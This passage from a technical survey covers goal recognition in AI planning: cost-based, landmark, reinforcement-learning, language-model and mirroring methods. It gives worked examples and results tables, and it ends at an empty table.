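The agent overlooks an item that is in front of it one time in five. The observer sees the agent open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This makes sense if the agent wants A, missed it in the most likely drawer, tried the only other drawer where it could be, and came back to check. The return to drawer 1 would be wasted effort if the agent knew where everything was. The probability that the agent wants only A rises from 0.40 to 0.53. The probability that it wants only B falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and the probability that it wants both falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

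To get these figures, a planner first calculates the expected cost of reaching each goal from the beliefs the agent might have. The recogniser then simulates the agent many times for each goal. At each step, the simulated agent usually picks the action with the lowest expected cost, but sometimes picks a worse one. The likelihood of the observations given a goal is the share of that goal's runs that contain them in order. If 300 of 10,000 runs do, the likelihood is 0.03. This method also avoids the error in the example with four plans of equal cost, because it counts all runs and not just the lowest-cost ones.

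With 10,000 runs per goal, the recogniser gave these results for the share of problems in which the true goal came first:

| Part of the plan observed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawers, 3 goals | 77% | 80% | 93% |
| Office, 3 goals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kitchen, 5 goals | 73% | 85% | 95% |

In the kitchen, the agent didn't know which of two cupboards held each ingredient and had to look. A kitchen problem took about 95 seconds. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that planners for such settings scale far worse than ordinary ones, so the method suits small domains with few goals. The output is again a probability for each goal on a list, although the paper's subtitle is "Inferring the Intention of a POMDP Agent".

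The observer must also know what the agent believes at the start. Ramírez and Geffner suggest giving the observer several possible sets of starting beliefs, each with its own prior, and inferring the goal and the beliefs together. They leave open what to do when the agent's model of the world differs from the observer's. If the cook opens a cupboard that the observer knows contains only jam jars, the cook may want a jar or may be looking for the spaghetti in the wrong place.

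## Judging goals without running a planner: landmarks, learned values and language models

Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method is slow because it has to run a planner while the agent acts. A recogniser can be much faster if it does the slow computation before the agent starts. Pereira and Meneguzzi did this in 2016 by listing each goal's landmarks, the facts that must be true at some point in every plan for that goal, and tracking which ones the agent had achieved. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) added new ways of scoring the goals and tested them on a larger set of problems.

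### Finding the landmarks

Finding every landmark is as hard as planning itself, so programs make do with the ones that are easy to find. Pereira and colleagues use an algorithm from 2004 by Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, which works backwards from the goal:

1. Every fact in the goal is a landmark.
2. For each landmark, the algorithm looks at all the actions that could make it true. If they share a precondition, that precondition is a candidate. For example, if every action that cooks spaghetti requires boiling water, boiling water is a candidate.
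3. The algorithm deletes all the actions that produce the candidate and checks whether the agent could still reach the goal. If not, the candidate is a landmark.

The check in step 3 would normally require solving a planning problem. To make it easy, the algorithm treats facts as permanent once they become true, so a pot of water can be cold and boiling at once. If the goal is unreachable even with this simplification, it is also unreachable in the real domain, so every landmark the algorithm confirms is genuine, though it may miss some.

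### A worked example with blocks

In an example from Pereira and colleagues, a robot hand stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start, D is on B, E is on A, and R and S are on the table. The observer sees the hand lift E off A and put it on D. RED has ten landmarks, some of which combine facts that must be true at the same time.

| Landmark for RED | Words that need it | Weight | Achieved? |
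|---|---|---|---|
| R is clear | RED | 1 | yes, from the start |
| R is clear and on the table, hand empty | RED | 1 | yes, from the start |
| D is clear and on B, hand empty | all three | 1/3 | yes, from the start |
| E is clear and on A, hand empty | all three | 1/3 | yes, from the start |
| Hand holds E, D is clear | RED, BED | 1/2 | yes, by the moves |
| E is on D | RED, BED | 1/2 | yes, by the moves |
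| Hand holds D | all three | 1/3 | not seen |
| D is on the table | all three | 1/3 | not seen |
| Hand holds R, E is clear | RED | 1 | no |
| R is on E | RED | 1 | no |

The simplest score is the share of landmarks achieved, which is 6 out of 10 for RED. But a landmark required for all three words is little help in telling which word the robot is spelling, so the second score weights each landmark by 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that require it. For RED, the weights of the achieved landmarks add up to 3.67 out of 6.33, or 0.58.

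| Score | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of landmarks achieved | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Rarer landmarks weighted more | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

A third version calculates the share separately for each fact in the goal and averages the results, which gives 0.67, 0.54 and 0.58. None of these scores is a probability, and the method uses no priors. The recogniser returns the goal with the highest score, or every goal whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest.

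RED is the correct answer, but the two moves count just as much towards BED, which also has E on D. RED scores higher because R was free from the start, while B was underneath D. The score therefore partly measures how close each goal was at the start, regardless of what the agent does. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, found that landmarks already true at the start bring no benefit, and that leaving them out improves recognition.

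When the observer misses actions, the recogniser can use the order of the landmarks to infer which ones the agent has already reached. If an agent has to pass four doors in a row and the observer first sees it at the third, the recogniser also marks the first two as passed. The recogniser can also use the domain to rule out goals. Once a cook has cracked the only egg, no action can make it whole again, so a boiled egg is no longer possible.

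### Speed and accuracy in 2019

Pereira and colleagues tested the landmark method on thousands of problems from 15 domains. It never took more than about 0.7 seconds, including the time to find the landmarks, while the cost-difference method took up to 20 minutes. In a domain where robots move containers around a dock, the landmark method was about 2,900 times faster.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. This table covers the blocks problems, which had about 20 candidate words each. The last row gives results for a fast method from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper that estimates plan costs without a full planner run. Each cell gives the share of problems in which the true word was among those returned, with the average number of words returned in brackets.

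| Part of the plan observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, top score only | 40% (1.1) | 51% (1.1) | 65% (1.1) | 85% (1.1) | 100% (1.1) |
| Landmarks, within 0.2 of the top | 86% (8.9) | 92% (7.8) | 99% (6.1) | 100% (3.8) | 100% (2.5) |
| Fast estimate from 2009 | 87% (7.8) | 87% (3.6) | 98% (2.6) | 98% (1.8) | 100% (1.5) |

Pereira and colleagues say their method is more accurate than nearly all the others when it uses the wider margin. But with that margin, it returned almost nine words out of 20 in the blocks domain when little of the plan was visible, and the 2009 estimate did about as well while returning fewer. The landmark method did better on long plans. With the whole plan visible in the dock domain, it always found the true goal, while the 2009 estimate found it 68 per cent of the time. The cost-difference method also did worse with the blocks,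 but its runs averaged about 21 minutes against a limit of 20, so the planner probably didn't finish in most of them.

Landmarks can also speed up the planner-based methods by discarding unlikely goals first. With the blocks, this filtering cut the cost-difference method's time by 62 to 78 per cent, but it often discarded the true goal. When 30 per cent of the plan was visible, filtering lowered accuracy from 75 to 47 per cent.

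### Goals that landmarks can't separate

Pereira and colleagues prove that if the observer sees the whole plan and no candidate goal contains another, the true goal always has the top score, though other goals may tie with it. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor past points *a* to *g*, and the candidate goals are stopping at *d* and stopping at *g*. When the agent reaches *d*, the first goal has 4 of 4 landmarks and the second has 4 of 7, so the recogniser ranks *d* higher even if the agent is heading for *g*. When the agent arrives at *g*, both goals have a full score.

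Like the cost difference, landmarks can't separate a goal from its unavoidable side effects, which count as landmarks whether or not the agent wants them. Some goals also have few landmarks. An agent crossing an open floor may have to visit only its starting point and destination, because it can go around any spot between them. Pereira and colleagues found few landmarks in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and accuracy there was low when little of the plan was visible. When 30 per cent of the plan or less was visible, the method was no better than competing methods in most domains, and sometimes worse, because the visible actions often included few landmarks. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) relaxes the all-or-nothing rule by comparing the observed facts with the probability of observing them.

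The averaged score also never falls. If an agent goes halfway to a place and turns back, that place keeps its score as a possible goal, whereas the cost difference would count the detour against it. The landmark method therefore tolerates stray actions but can't use wasted effort as evidence.

### Learning what each action is worth

Landmarks still require a written planning domain. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) replaces the domain with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones lead to rewards. The program trains separately for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and nothing otherwise. It learns a value Q(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. Each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, so an action that reaches the goal immediately is worth 100 and one that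 leaves another step to go is worth 90.

To recognise a goal, the simplest method adds up the values of the observed actions under each goal and picks the highest total. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, three steps from goal A on the left and three from goal B on the right, and takes two steps left. With fully learned values, the totals are:

| | First step left | Second step left | Total |
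|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 81 | 90 | 171 |
| Goal B | 66 | 59 | 125 |

The sum favors nearby goals, because their values are high whatever the agent does. If A were one step to the right and B ten steps to the left, a step to the left would be worth 81 for A and only 39 for B, even though the agent had just walked away from A. A second method instead turns the values into probabilities for the actions available in each state and compares those with what the agent did.

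Amado and colleagues tested both methods on blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with four candidate goals per problem. They deliberately chose goals close together, which made the problems harder but also partly hid the weakness of the sum. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Part of the plan observed | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks: learned probabilities | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
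| Blocks: cost difference | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Hanoi: learned probabilities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Hanoi: cost difference | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grid: learned probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Grid: cost difference | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The differences are large, but each figure comes from only ten problems. Mistakes by the agent also changed the ranking. In the blocks domain, when the agent made two bad moves and two more to recover, and the observer saw half of its actions, the score for learned probabilities fell to 0.40. The sum of values scored 0.90 and the cost difference 0.71.

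Recognition is very fast once the program has learned the values, because it only has to look them up. The practice takes longer than running a planner once for each goal, but it happens beforehand. Someone has to provide an environment for the program to practise in, but they don't have to write down preconditions and effects. In these tests, software generated the environments from written planning domains.

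### When the list of goals changes

Amado and colleagues' program has to train again before it can recognise a new candidate goal. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of tests for this problem. Gym is a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. In these tests, the recogniser first learns about the environment, then receives the candidate goals, and only then observes an agent's behaviour.

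The recognisers adapt in different ways. DRACO trains a new neural network for each goal. GC-DRACO trains one network that takes the goal as an input, so a new goal needs no further training. BG-GRAML learns to judge whether two journeys lead to the same place, and compares the observed journey with examples for each new goal. These are the shares of correct answers after the first half of a journey:

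| | Robot arm | Parking a car | Maze of four rooms | Maze with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 86% | 95% | 79% | 81% |
| GC-DRACO | 84% | 54% | 22% | 26% |
| BG-GRAML | 95% | 88% | 80% | 42% |

In the mazes, GC-DRACO did about as well as guessing among four or five goals, even when it saw the whole journey. Accepting a new goal without training is of little use if the network has never learned how to reach that goal. BG-GRAML is a compromise, but it needs example journeys for every new goal, which someone must record or a planner must generate.

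### Asking a language model

A language model can take a written planning domain and a new list of goals as input without further training. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested four models this way. Their prompt describes the model as an expert in goal recognition and provides the domain in PDDL, the objects, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model must give each goal a score between 0 and 1 so that the scores add up to 1, list the goals tied for first place, and then explain its reasoning. The prompt contains no solved examples.

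They used four domains from the same collection of problems as the landmark work:

- blocks, with about 20 candidate goals
- activities on a university campus, with two
- deliveries by truck, with about seven
- the dock robots, also with about seven, and plans of about 52 actions.

The baseline was the landmark recogniser. The table shows how often the true goal was among those tied for first place.

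| Part of the plan observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small model that anyone can download, appears to beat landmarks when little of the plan is visible because it returns more goals. With 10 per cent of the plan visible, it returned 4.9 goals on average, against 1.3 for landmarks. If each recogniser had to choose one of its returned goals at random, GPT-OSS would be right about 27 per cent of the time and landmarks 39 per cent. GPT-OSS would be ahead only with the whole plan visible, at 94 per cent against 89.

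GPT-4o made some use of the additional evidence. It returned 4.1 goals on average at the start of the table and 1.8 at the end, so the chance that one picked at random was right doubled from 16 to 32 per cent. Gusmão and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, because its accuracy is about the same at both ends, that it relies on general knowledge and doesn't use the additional evidence. It still used the evidence badly. In one case with 70 per cent of the plan visible, it justified its answer with two blocks that the agent had not touched.

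Another surprise is that GPT-OSS did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, probably because it did more work before answering. GPT-OSS generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200, which had to include all the scores and the explanation. But length alone is not enough, since Qwen generated even more than GPT-OSS and often returned nothing usable.

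The prompt probably made the results worse. It omits the fact that some actions may be missing, so an incomplete sequence can look impossible, for example when a hand puts down a block it never picked up. Qwen sometimes refused to continue for this reason, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score. The prompt also requires the scores before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering has to score the goals before it has analysed the actions.

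### Reading the domain or remembering it

GPT-OSS improves when it is given more observed actions, so it must be using them. It is harder to tell whether it also uses the domain description. The description lists what "stack" requires and changes, but a model trained on many blocks puzzles would already have learned this. In some of its explanations, GPT-OSS works out which facts would be true after an action and counts how many of them each goal contains, but it could be getting the action's effects from either the description or its training.

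Earlier planning studies cited by Gusmão and colleagues found that language models did much worse when researchers replaced the familiar names of actions and objects. Gusmão and colleagues leave this test for goal recognition to future work. A stricter version would keep the name "stack" but change what the action does, so that a model relying on memory would get the wrong answer. So far, the results show that one model can combine observations in familiar domains, but they don't show that it can recognise goals from an unfamiliar description.

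### One planner's habits

Many goals have several equally good plans, and a planner's search method determines which one it finds. In February 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues argued that the standard test sets are biased towards certain plans, because they were generated by planners with similar search methods and include no alternative plans for the same goal. A recogniser can do well on these tests and still fail with an agent that plans differently. To test this, they generated five plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's problem set and ran the landmark recogniser on all of them. The table shows the share of its answers that were right when a goal counts as recognised only if the recogniser succeeds on a minimum number of the five plans.

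| Part of the plan observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one plan | 57% | 78% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| At least three plans | 31% | 61% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| All five plans | 13% | 35% | 54% | 77% | 93% |

Part of the fall would happen even if planners had no systematic biases. A recogniser with an 80 per cent chance of success on any plan would succeed on all five only 33 per cent of the time. Success also depends partly on chance because each plan loses a different random set of actions.

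Abdelwahed and colleagues also compare the results with those on the old test set, using a measure that gives credit for rejecting wrong goals. On the old set, the recogniser scored 85 per cent with a tenth of the plan visible and 95 per cent with half. With the same fractions visible on the new set, it scored 76 and 91 per cent if it had to succeed on all five plans, and 82 and 97 per cent if three were enough. The study shows that success on one plan does not reliably predict success on others, but it does not establish how much of the problem comes from the planner.

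The finding casts most doubt on the 2019 accuracy figures for landmarks on partly visible plans. The figures for complete plans are more reliable because the proof for complete plans applies whichever planner the agent uses. The speed advantage of landmarks also doesn't depend on the choice of plan. The language-model study used the same collection of problems, so its comparisons are also uncertain when little of the plan is visible. Nobody has tested whether the new plans would reduce accuracy more for language models or for landmarks. The planner's choice of plan is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o did so badly with complete plans.

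Amado and colleagues also took their test plans from a single planner. They chose problems with several optimal plans, and the values in their reported results were learned through practice rather than from a planner, so their recogniser had no obvious way to learn patterns specific to that planner. But they didn't test it on several plans for the same goal. The Gym tests used no planner but have a related problem. Shamir and colleagues used the same trained agents to produce the test behaviour and to support the recognisers, so a high score may partly be due to this overlap.

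## Mirroring: recognising goals in continuous space

A plan library or planning domain can list separate actions such as stacking a block, opening a panel or draining spaghetti, but it can't list every movement open to a robot driving across a room. The robot can set off at any angle and turn at any moment, so infinitely many routes lead to every place in the room. *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring* (Vered, Kaminka and Biham, 2016) introduced a recogniser for such cases that uses a motion planner, the kind of program a robot uses to find its own way around obstacles.

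Mirroring is named after mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey handles an object and when it sees another animal do so. Similarly, the observer interprets another agent's movements with the planner it uses for its own. Tambe and Rosenbloom's simulated pilot also reused its own knowledge, but somebody had written its manoeuvres beforehand, whereas a planner can find a route that nobody has stored.

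### Why a grid is not enough

To represent a room in a plan library or an ordinary planning domain, people usually divide the floor into squares and treat each move from one square to the next as an action. Suppose a robot drives towards one of two goals in neighbouring squares at the far end of a room. Its exact heading may show early on which goal it is driving towards. But if both routes cross the same squares until the last one, an observer who records only squares cannot tell which goal it is until the robot enters that last square.

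*Plan Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Kaminka, Vered and Agmon, 2018) proves that this can happen with squares of any size. It also proves that if the exact path distinguishes two goals, some grid is fine enough to distinguish them too. The problem therefore comes from fixing the grid before knowing where the goals are.

Ramírez and Geffner's formula has a different problem, because one of its two plans has to avoid the observations. In an open room, a route can avoid an observed point by passing very slightly to one side, which barely changes its length. The observer therefore learns little more from that plan than the length of the shortest route. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, add that no motion planner of the time could find a route that may pass through some of the observed points but not all of them. Pereira later tried to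 get around this by changing the costs, with the poor results described earlier.

### Two routes to each goal

Mirroring does without the plan that avoids the observations. Before the agent moves, the planner finds the shortest route from the starting point to each goal, which is the *ideal plan*. After each observation, the recogniser does the following:

1. It adds the newly observed stretch to the agent's path so far.
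2. For each goal, it has the planner find the shortest route from the agent's latest position, and joins this to the observed path.
3. It compares the cost of the joined route with the cost of the ideal plan.

The score for a goal G is

score(G) = cost(ideal plan) / (cost(observed path) + cost(new route to G)).

The score equals 1 if the agent has wasted no effort, and it falls as the detour grows. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores makes them add up to 1.

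The joined route always fits the observations, even if it follows an agent all the way to the north door and then doubles back to the south door. The comparison with the ideal plan counts against the south door, because an agent that wanted to go there probably would not have gone to the north door first.

For example, take an open floor with distance as the cost. An agent starts at (0, 0) and moves in a straight line to (3, 1). Goal A is at (10, 0) and goal B is at (0, 10).

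| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal plan | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Observed path | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| New route from (3, 1) | 7.07 | 9.49 |
| Observed path plus new route | 10.23 | 12.65 |
| Score | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Share of the total | 55% | 45% |

The ranking is sensible, but the percentages are not probabilities in the sense of the earlier sections. If the agent now turns and walks straight to A, the score for B falls to 0.41 by the time it arrives, so A gets only 70 per cent even though the agent has reached it.

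Kaminka and colleagues use the score in Bayes' rule as the probability that an agent with a given goal will follow a given route. They calculate it by dividing the cost of the ideal plan by the cost of that route, which gives every shortest route a probability of 1. If two routes round a pillar tie for shortest, the agent can't be certain to take both, so the score works better for ranking goals than as a probability.

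The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the unit of measurement. If the likelihood were e^(−extra cost), as in the simplified formula that Zhang and colleagues tested, A would get 92 per cent with distances in metres and practically 100 per cent with distances in decimetres. The ratio also measures a detour relative to the length of the trip. One wasted metre lowers the score by about 1 per cent on a 100-metre route and by a third on a 2-metre route.

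Vered and colleagues suggest this is why the ratio did better than a cost difference on 12 navigation problems. But the score they compared it with was inversely proportional to the difference, so the test provides little evidence about Ramírez and Geffner's exponential formula. The ratio can also fall slowly for distant goals when the agent moves away from them. If an agent walks one metre towards a goal two metres away, and the only other goal is 100 metres away in the opposite direction, the near goal scores 1 and the distant goal 0.98.

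In discrete domains, leaving out the plan that avoids the observations makes almost no difference to the ranking. Kaminka and colleagues ran both methods on 450 of the standard problems that Ramírez and Geffner had used. The results differed on only two, which were versions of the same problem. On these, Ramírez and Geffner's method ranked the true goal alone in first place, while mirroring tied it with two other goals. The planner failed on four more problems, and so did both methods.

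Kaminka and colleagues describe their field as the study of an agent's "hidden mental attitudes", but the output here is a location. Like the cost difference and landmarks, mirroring can't distinguish a goal from its unavoidable side effects, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' complaint also applies to it. For example, if there were a third goal at (20, 0), an agent walking straight towards it from (0, 0) would also score 1 for A until it passed A.

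### Fewer calls to the planner

When Ramírez and Geffner's method runs online, each new observation changes both of the plans it needs for each goal. In mirroring, the ideal plans never change, so the planner finds each one only once. With *g* goals and *n* observations, the two methods make the following numbers of planner calls.

| | Calls | With 10 goals and 25 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, run online | 2*gn* | 500 |
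| Mirroring | *g*(*n* + 1) | 260 |
| Mirroring without any replanning | *g* | 10 |

Mirroring roughly halves the work, but the number of calls still grows with every observation. In 2017, Vered and Kaminka added two rules of thumb to reduce that number further.

To decide whether to replan, the recogniser measures how far the agent's new position is from the latest route to each goal. If the nearest route leads to the goal already ranked first, the recogniser keeps the ranking and doesn't call the planner. It only cuts off the part of each route that the agent has already passed. Otherwise, it replans for every goal.

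Under the other rule, the recogniser permanently removes a goal if the angle between the agent's heading and the route to that goal exceeds a threshold, which was 120° in the experiments. Vered and Kaminka based this rule on studies in which people expected movements to continue in a straight line. In the example above, both goals remain after the agent's first move. If the agent then turns towards A, the angle to B soon exceeds 120° and only A remains.

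Vered and Kaminka prove that a recogniser that never replans makes exactly one planner call per goal, while one that always replans and never drops a goal makes as many calls as the original method. These guarantees don't cover accuracy. Dropping goals is risky because a recogniser that wrongly drops the true goal can't identify it even after seeing the whole path. Suppose a long wall stands between the agent and its goal, and the ways round the two ends are equally short. If the planner's path goes round the left end and the agent goes right, the recogniser may drop the true goal at once.

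Vered and Kaminka tested the rules in a simulated three-dimensional space with obstacles. They chose 11 points and generated two near-optimal paths from each point to each of the others, which gave 220 problems with ten candidate goals each. The recogniser received between 20 and 76 points along each path, and each planner call could last up to one second. In the table, "true goal first" is the share of observations after which the recogniser ranked the true goal first. "Still to come" is the share of observations remaining when the recogniser began ranking the true goal first without later changing its answer, counting failures as zero.

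| | Planner calls | Planning time | True goal first | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always replan | 265 | 105 s | 20% | 22% |
| Replan only when needed | 149 | 50 s | 34% | 25% |
| Drop goals | 151 | 75 s | 41% | 42% |
| Both rules | 91 | 36 s | 40% | 42% |
| Never replan | 9 | 7 s | 10% | 7% |

Without replanning, recognition was no better than guessing among ten goals. The two rules together cut planner calls by about two thirds and improved recognition. Vered and Kaminka explain that with fewer goals left, fewer wrong ones can rank first. Another likely reason is that the planner builds its routes from random samples, so each new call can change a goal's score by chance.

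The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In 2018 Kaminka and colleagues reported that the version without the rules ranked the true goal first 35 per cent of the time, instead of 20, with the same planner and apparently the same 220 problems. Compared with that result, the two rules together add about 5 percentage points, not 20, although they still let the recogniser settle much earlier.

The rules also help less when goals are close together. Vered and Kaminka added nine points near the existing goals, which gave 380 problems with about twice as many candidates. The true goal ranked first 26 per cent of the time with both rules and 20 per cent without them. Planner calls fell from 517 to 287, a smaller reduction than before, because an agent heading for one goal is rarely heading away from its neighbours.

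### The planner has to suit the task

Mirroring works with existing planners, but better with some than with others. Kaminka and colleagues compared four planners on the 220 navigation problems, without using the two rules.

| Planner | What it guarantees | True goal first | Still to come | Share of allowed time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRRT | nearly shortest route, given enough time | 35% | 26% | 28% |
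| RRT* | shortest route, given enough time | 33% | 23% | 100% |
| RRTConnect | nothing about length | 21% | 8% | 22% |
| KPIECE1 | nothing about length | 22% | 10% | 34% |

A planner that returns a needlessly winding route to the true goal makes the agent look as if it is going somewhere else. The fast planner in Ramírez and Geffner's experiments caused similar errors in the blocks problems. The navigation tests also favour planners that look for short routes, because the observed paths came from RRT* itself, which ran for up to five minutes per path. If an agent cared less about distance, its goal might be harder to recognise with any of the four planners.

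The planner must also weigh the same factors as the agent. A delivery robot that avoids crowded corridors would appear to wander if the observer's planner considered only distance. A planner for a small robot may route a large one through a gap that is too narrow for it. An off-the-shelf planner therefore needs no modification, but someone must still choose one whose plans match how the agent moves.

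With a suitable planner, recognition can be useful before the agent arrives. Vered and Kaminka simulated two robots on the same football team. One drove to one of four places on the pitch, and the other had to work out which and take up a matching position. Across 12 combinations of starting point and goal, the second robot needed an average of 8.8 seconds if it knew the goal from the start, 15.7 with mirroring, and 22.6 if it waited for its teammate to arrive. Mirroring recovered about half of the time lost by waiting. But the fuller results in Vered's doctoral thesis, *Mirroring* (2018), show that the mirroring robot drove about 40 per cent further than one that knew the goal, because it set off before it was sure.

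Kaminka and colleagues used the same football simulation to measure how a grid affects recognition. They divided the pitch into squares the size of a robot and moved each observed position to the centre of its square. Recognition was worse with the grid for every combination of starting point and goal. In one case, when goals were ranked after each observation, the true goal came first 47 per cent of the time with exact positions and 5 per cent of the time with the grid.

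### Shapes, and a comparison with people

Mirroring can also recognise which shape someone is drawing before the drawing is finished. Vered and colleagues asked three people to draw regular polygons with three to eight sides, 18 drawings in all, and gave the recogniser each drawing one side at a time. No existing planner fitted this task, so they wrote one. Given an unfinished drawing and a target shape, it completes the shape or reports that this is impossible, for example when the target is a triangle and the drawing already has four sides.

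The score in this task compares angles instead of lengths. A regular pentagon has angles of 108° and a square has angles of 90°, so an average observed angle of 100° is slightly closer to a pentagon. Neat drawing matters most for shapes with many sides, since the angles of regular seven-sided and eight-sided shapes differ by only about 6°.

Kaminka and colleagues also tried rounding the observed angles. Rounding to whole degrees made little difference. When they rounded to the nearest 40°, an octagon ranked first after 13 per cent of observations, down from 75 per cent, but hexagons were unaffected. This makes sense because angles of 129° and 135° both round to 120°, so seven-sided shapes and octagons look like regular hexagons.

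Twenty people saw the same drawings, with the six possible shapes always in view. After each new side, they gave their best guess, ranked the other shapes they thought likely and listed any they considered impossible. Mirroring's best guesses were about as accurate as people's, or slightly less so, for every shape except triangles, where people did much better. Many people had guessed "triangle" after seeing a single side, when all six shapes were still equally possible. Always guessing this way gives the correct answer only when the shape is a triangle.

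People also ruled shapes out too early. Some excluded a shape after the first side, which can't be justified, and they often excluded the correct one. The recogniser made this mistake only with the seven-sided shapes, where the drawings were least accurate, and less often than people did. It also identified the shape for certain after seeing less of the drawing, except with hexagons, where the two were about equal.

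In the navigation test, 19 people watched an object move towards one of six points along 12 paths. They settled on the right answer sooner than mirroring did for two of the ordinary goals, but did much worse with a point in mid-air between two floors and another on the far side of the lower floor. They kept leaving these two out of their rankings, although all six points stayed on display. Vered and colleagues infer that people have their own ideas about what can be a goal. In Bayesian terms, people seem to give some places a very low prior, whereas mirroring treats all six alike.

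Half of the paths included a detour that passed near other goals. Detours generally harmed people's judgements more than mirroring's, and for some goals mirroring ranked the true goal first more often when the path had a detour. These detours made the possible goals harder to tell apart, unlike the exaggerated movements that helped people in Berkovitz's experiments.

The navigation test used a single starting point and two paths per goal, so it can't establish how people judge movement in general. Vered and colleagues conclude that mirroring is a robust tool but not yet a good model of human recognition.

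### When examples are available

Mirroring neither needs nor can use examples of how the agent usually moves. Vered's thesis compares it with a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model that learns from recorded paths which positions tend to follow which, and which served as the plan library. The test used 110 navigation problems, with a separate model trained on 20 near-optimal paths for each problem.

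| | True goal first | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 37.2% | 27.5% |
| Library learned from 20 paths | 37.4% | 26.3% |
| Library learned from 95 paths | 46.8% | 37.4% |

The two methods were equal when the library had 20 paths, and the library was clearly better when it had 95. The smaller library took five and a half hours to train and the larger one took 11. The test favoured the library because the agent always followed a familiar kind of path. Vered did not test the library on unfamiliar plans, where she thought mirroring was obviously better. A company that has recorded thousands of trips between the same few places should probably use a library, but an observer in a new building has no recorded trips to build one from.

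### Mirroring with landmarks

Vered also used landmarks to reduce the number of goals the planner has to consider. Facts such as "R is on E" don't exist on an open floor, so she defined a landmark there as a rectangular area around a goal. The nearest visible walls set the edges of the area, and if two goals share an area, the program divides it between them. An agent has to enter the area to reach the goal. If the agent enters and then leaves, the recogniser assumes it has passed the goal and stops considering that goal. In discrete domains, the recogniser uses the last landmark before the goal in the same way.

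The table shows the results for the navigation problems and two standard planning domains. "True goal kept" is how often the recogniser had not dropped the true goal.

| | Mirroring | Mirroring with landmarks | Landmarks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: time | 105 s | 86 s | 0.02 s |
| Navigation: true goal first | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| Navigation: true goal kept | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Deliveries: time | 54 s | 14 s | 0.6 s |
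| Deliveries: true goal first | 27% | 49% | 41% |
| Deliveries: true goal kept | 95% | 62% | 56% |
| Satellites: time | 94 s | 5 s | 1.1 s |
| Satellites: true goal first | 36% | 73% | 64% |
| Satellites: true goal kept | 100% | 82% | 78% |

The combination ranked the true goal first most often in all three domains, but it dropped the true goal between 18 and 38 per cent of the time. This makes it a poor choice when missing the true goal would have serious consequences, for example when the observer is guarding a building. The recogniser assumes that agents never turn back, so a visitor who walks past a door and returns to it would mislead it. In seven other domains, both versions of mirroring ran out of time, and only the method that used landmarks without mirroring gave an answer.

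### Storing the routes in advance

Even a few planner calls can be too many for a moving robot. The navigation tests counted only the length of a route, but a real robot also has a limited speed and can't turn on the spot at full speed. A planner that takes such limits into account can need minutes for a single answer. Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi (2023), in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space*, therefore do all the planning before the agent sets off:

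1. For each goal, a planner finds one or more short routes, each consisting of a few points joined by straight lines.
2. The program assigns speeds and times to these points and joins them with smooth curves, which approximate how a robot would move.
3. It stores the resulting trajectories, which specify where the robot should be at each moment.

Once the agent is moving, the recogniser only measures distances. For each stored trajectory, it calculates the average straight-line distance *d* between where the agent was at each observation and where the trajectory says it should have been at that time. The score is

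1 − e^(−1/*d*),

which is close to 1 when *d* is small and falls towards 0 as *d* grows. If there are several trajectories for a goal, the recogniser averages their scores.

In the earlier example, an agent heading straight for A at the same speed would have reached (3.16, 0) by the time the observed agent is at (3, 1). The two points are about 1.0 apart, so A scores 0.63. For B, the distance is 3.7 and the score is 0.24. After normalising, A gets 73 per cent and B gets 27 per cent.

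Tesch and colleagues tested the method on maps from the computer game StarCraft, with a simulated two-wheeled robot and seven candidate goals per problem. Each recogniser was given six points along the path. "Correct" in the table means the share of the recogniser's answers that matched the true goal. The times are averages over the maps.

| | Correct | Planner calls | Time beforehand | Time while observing |
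|---|---|---|---|---|
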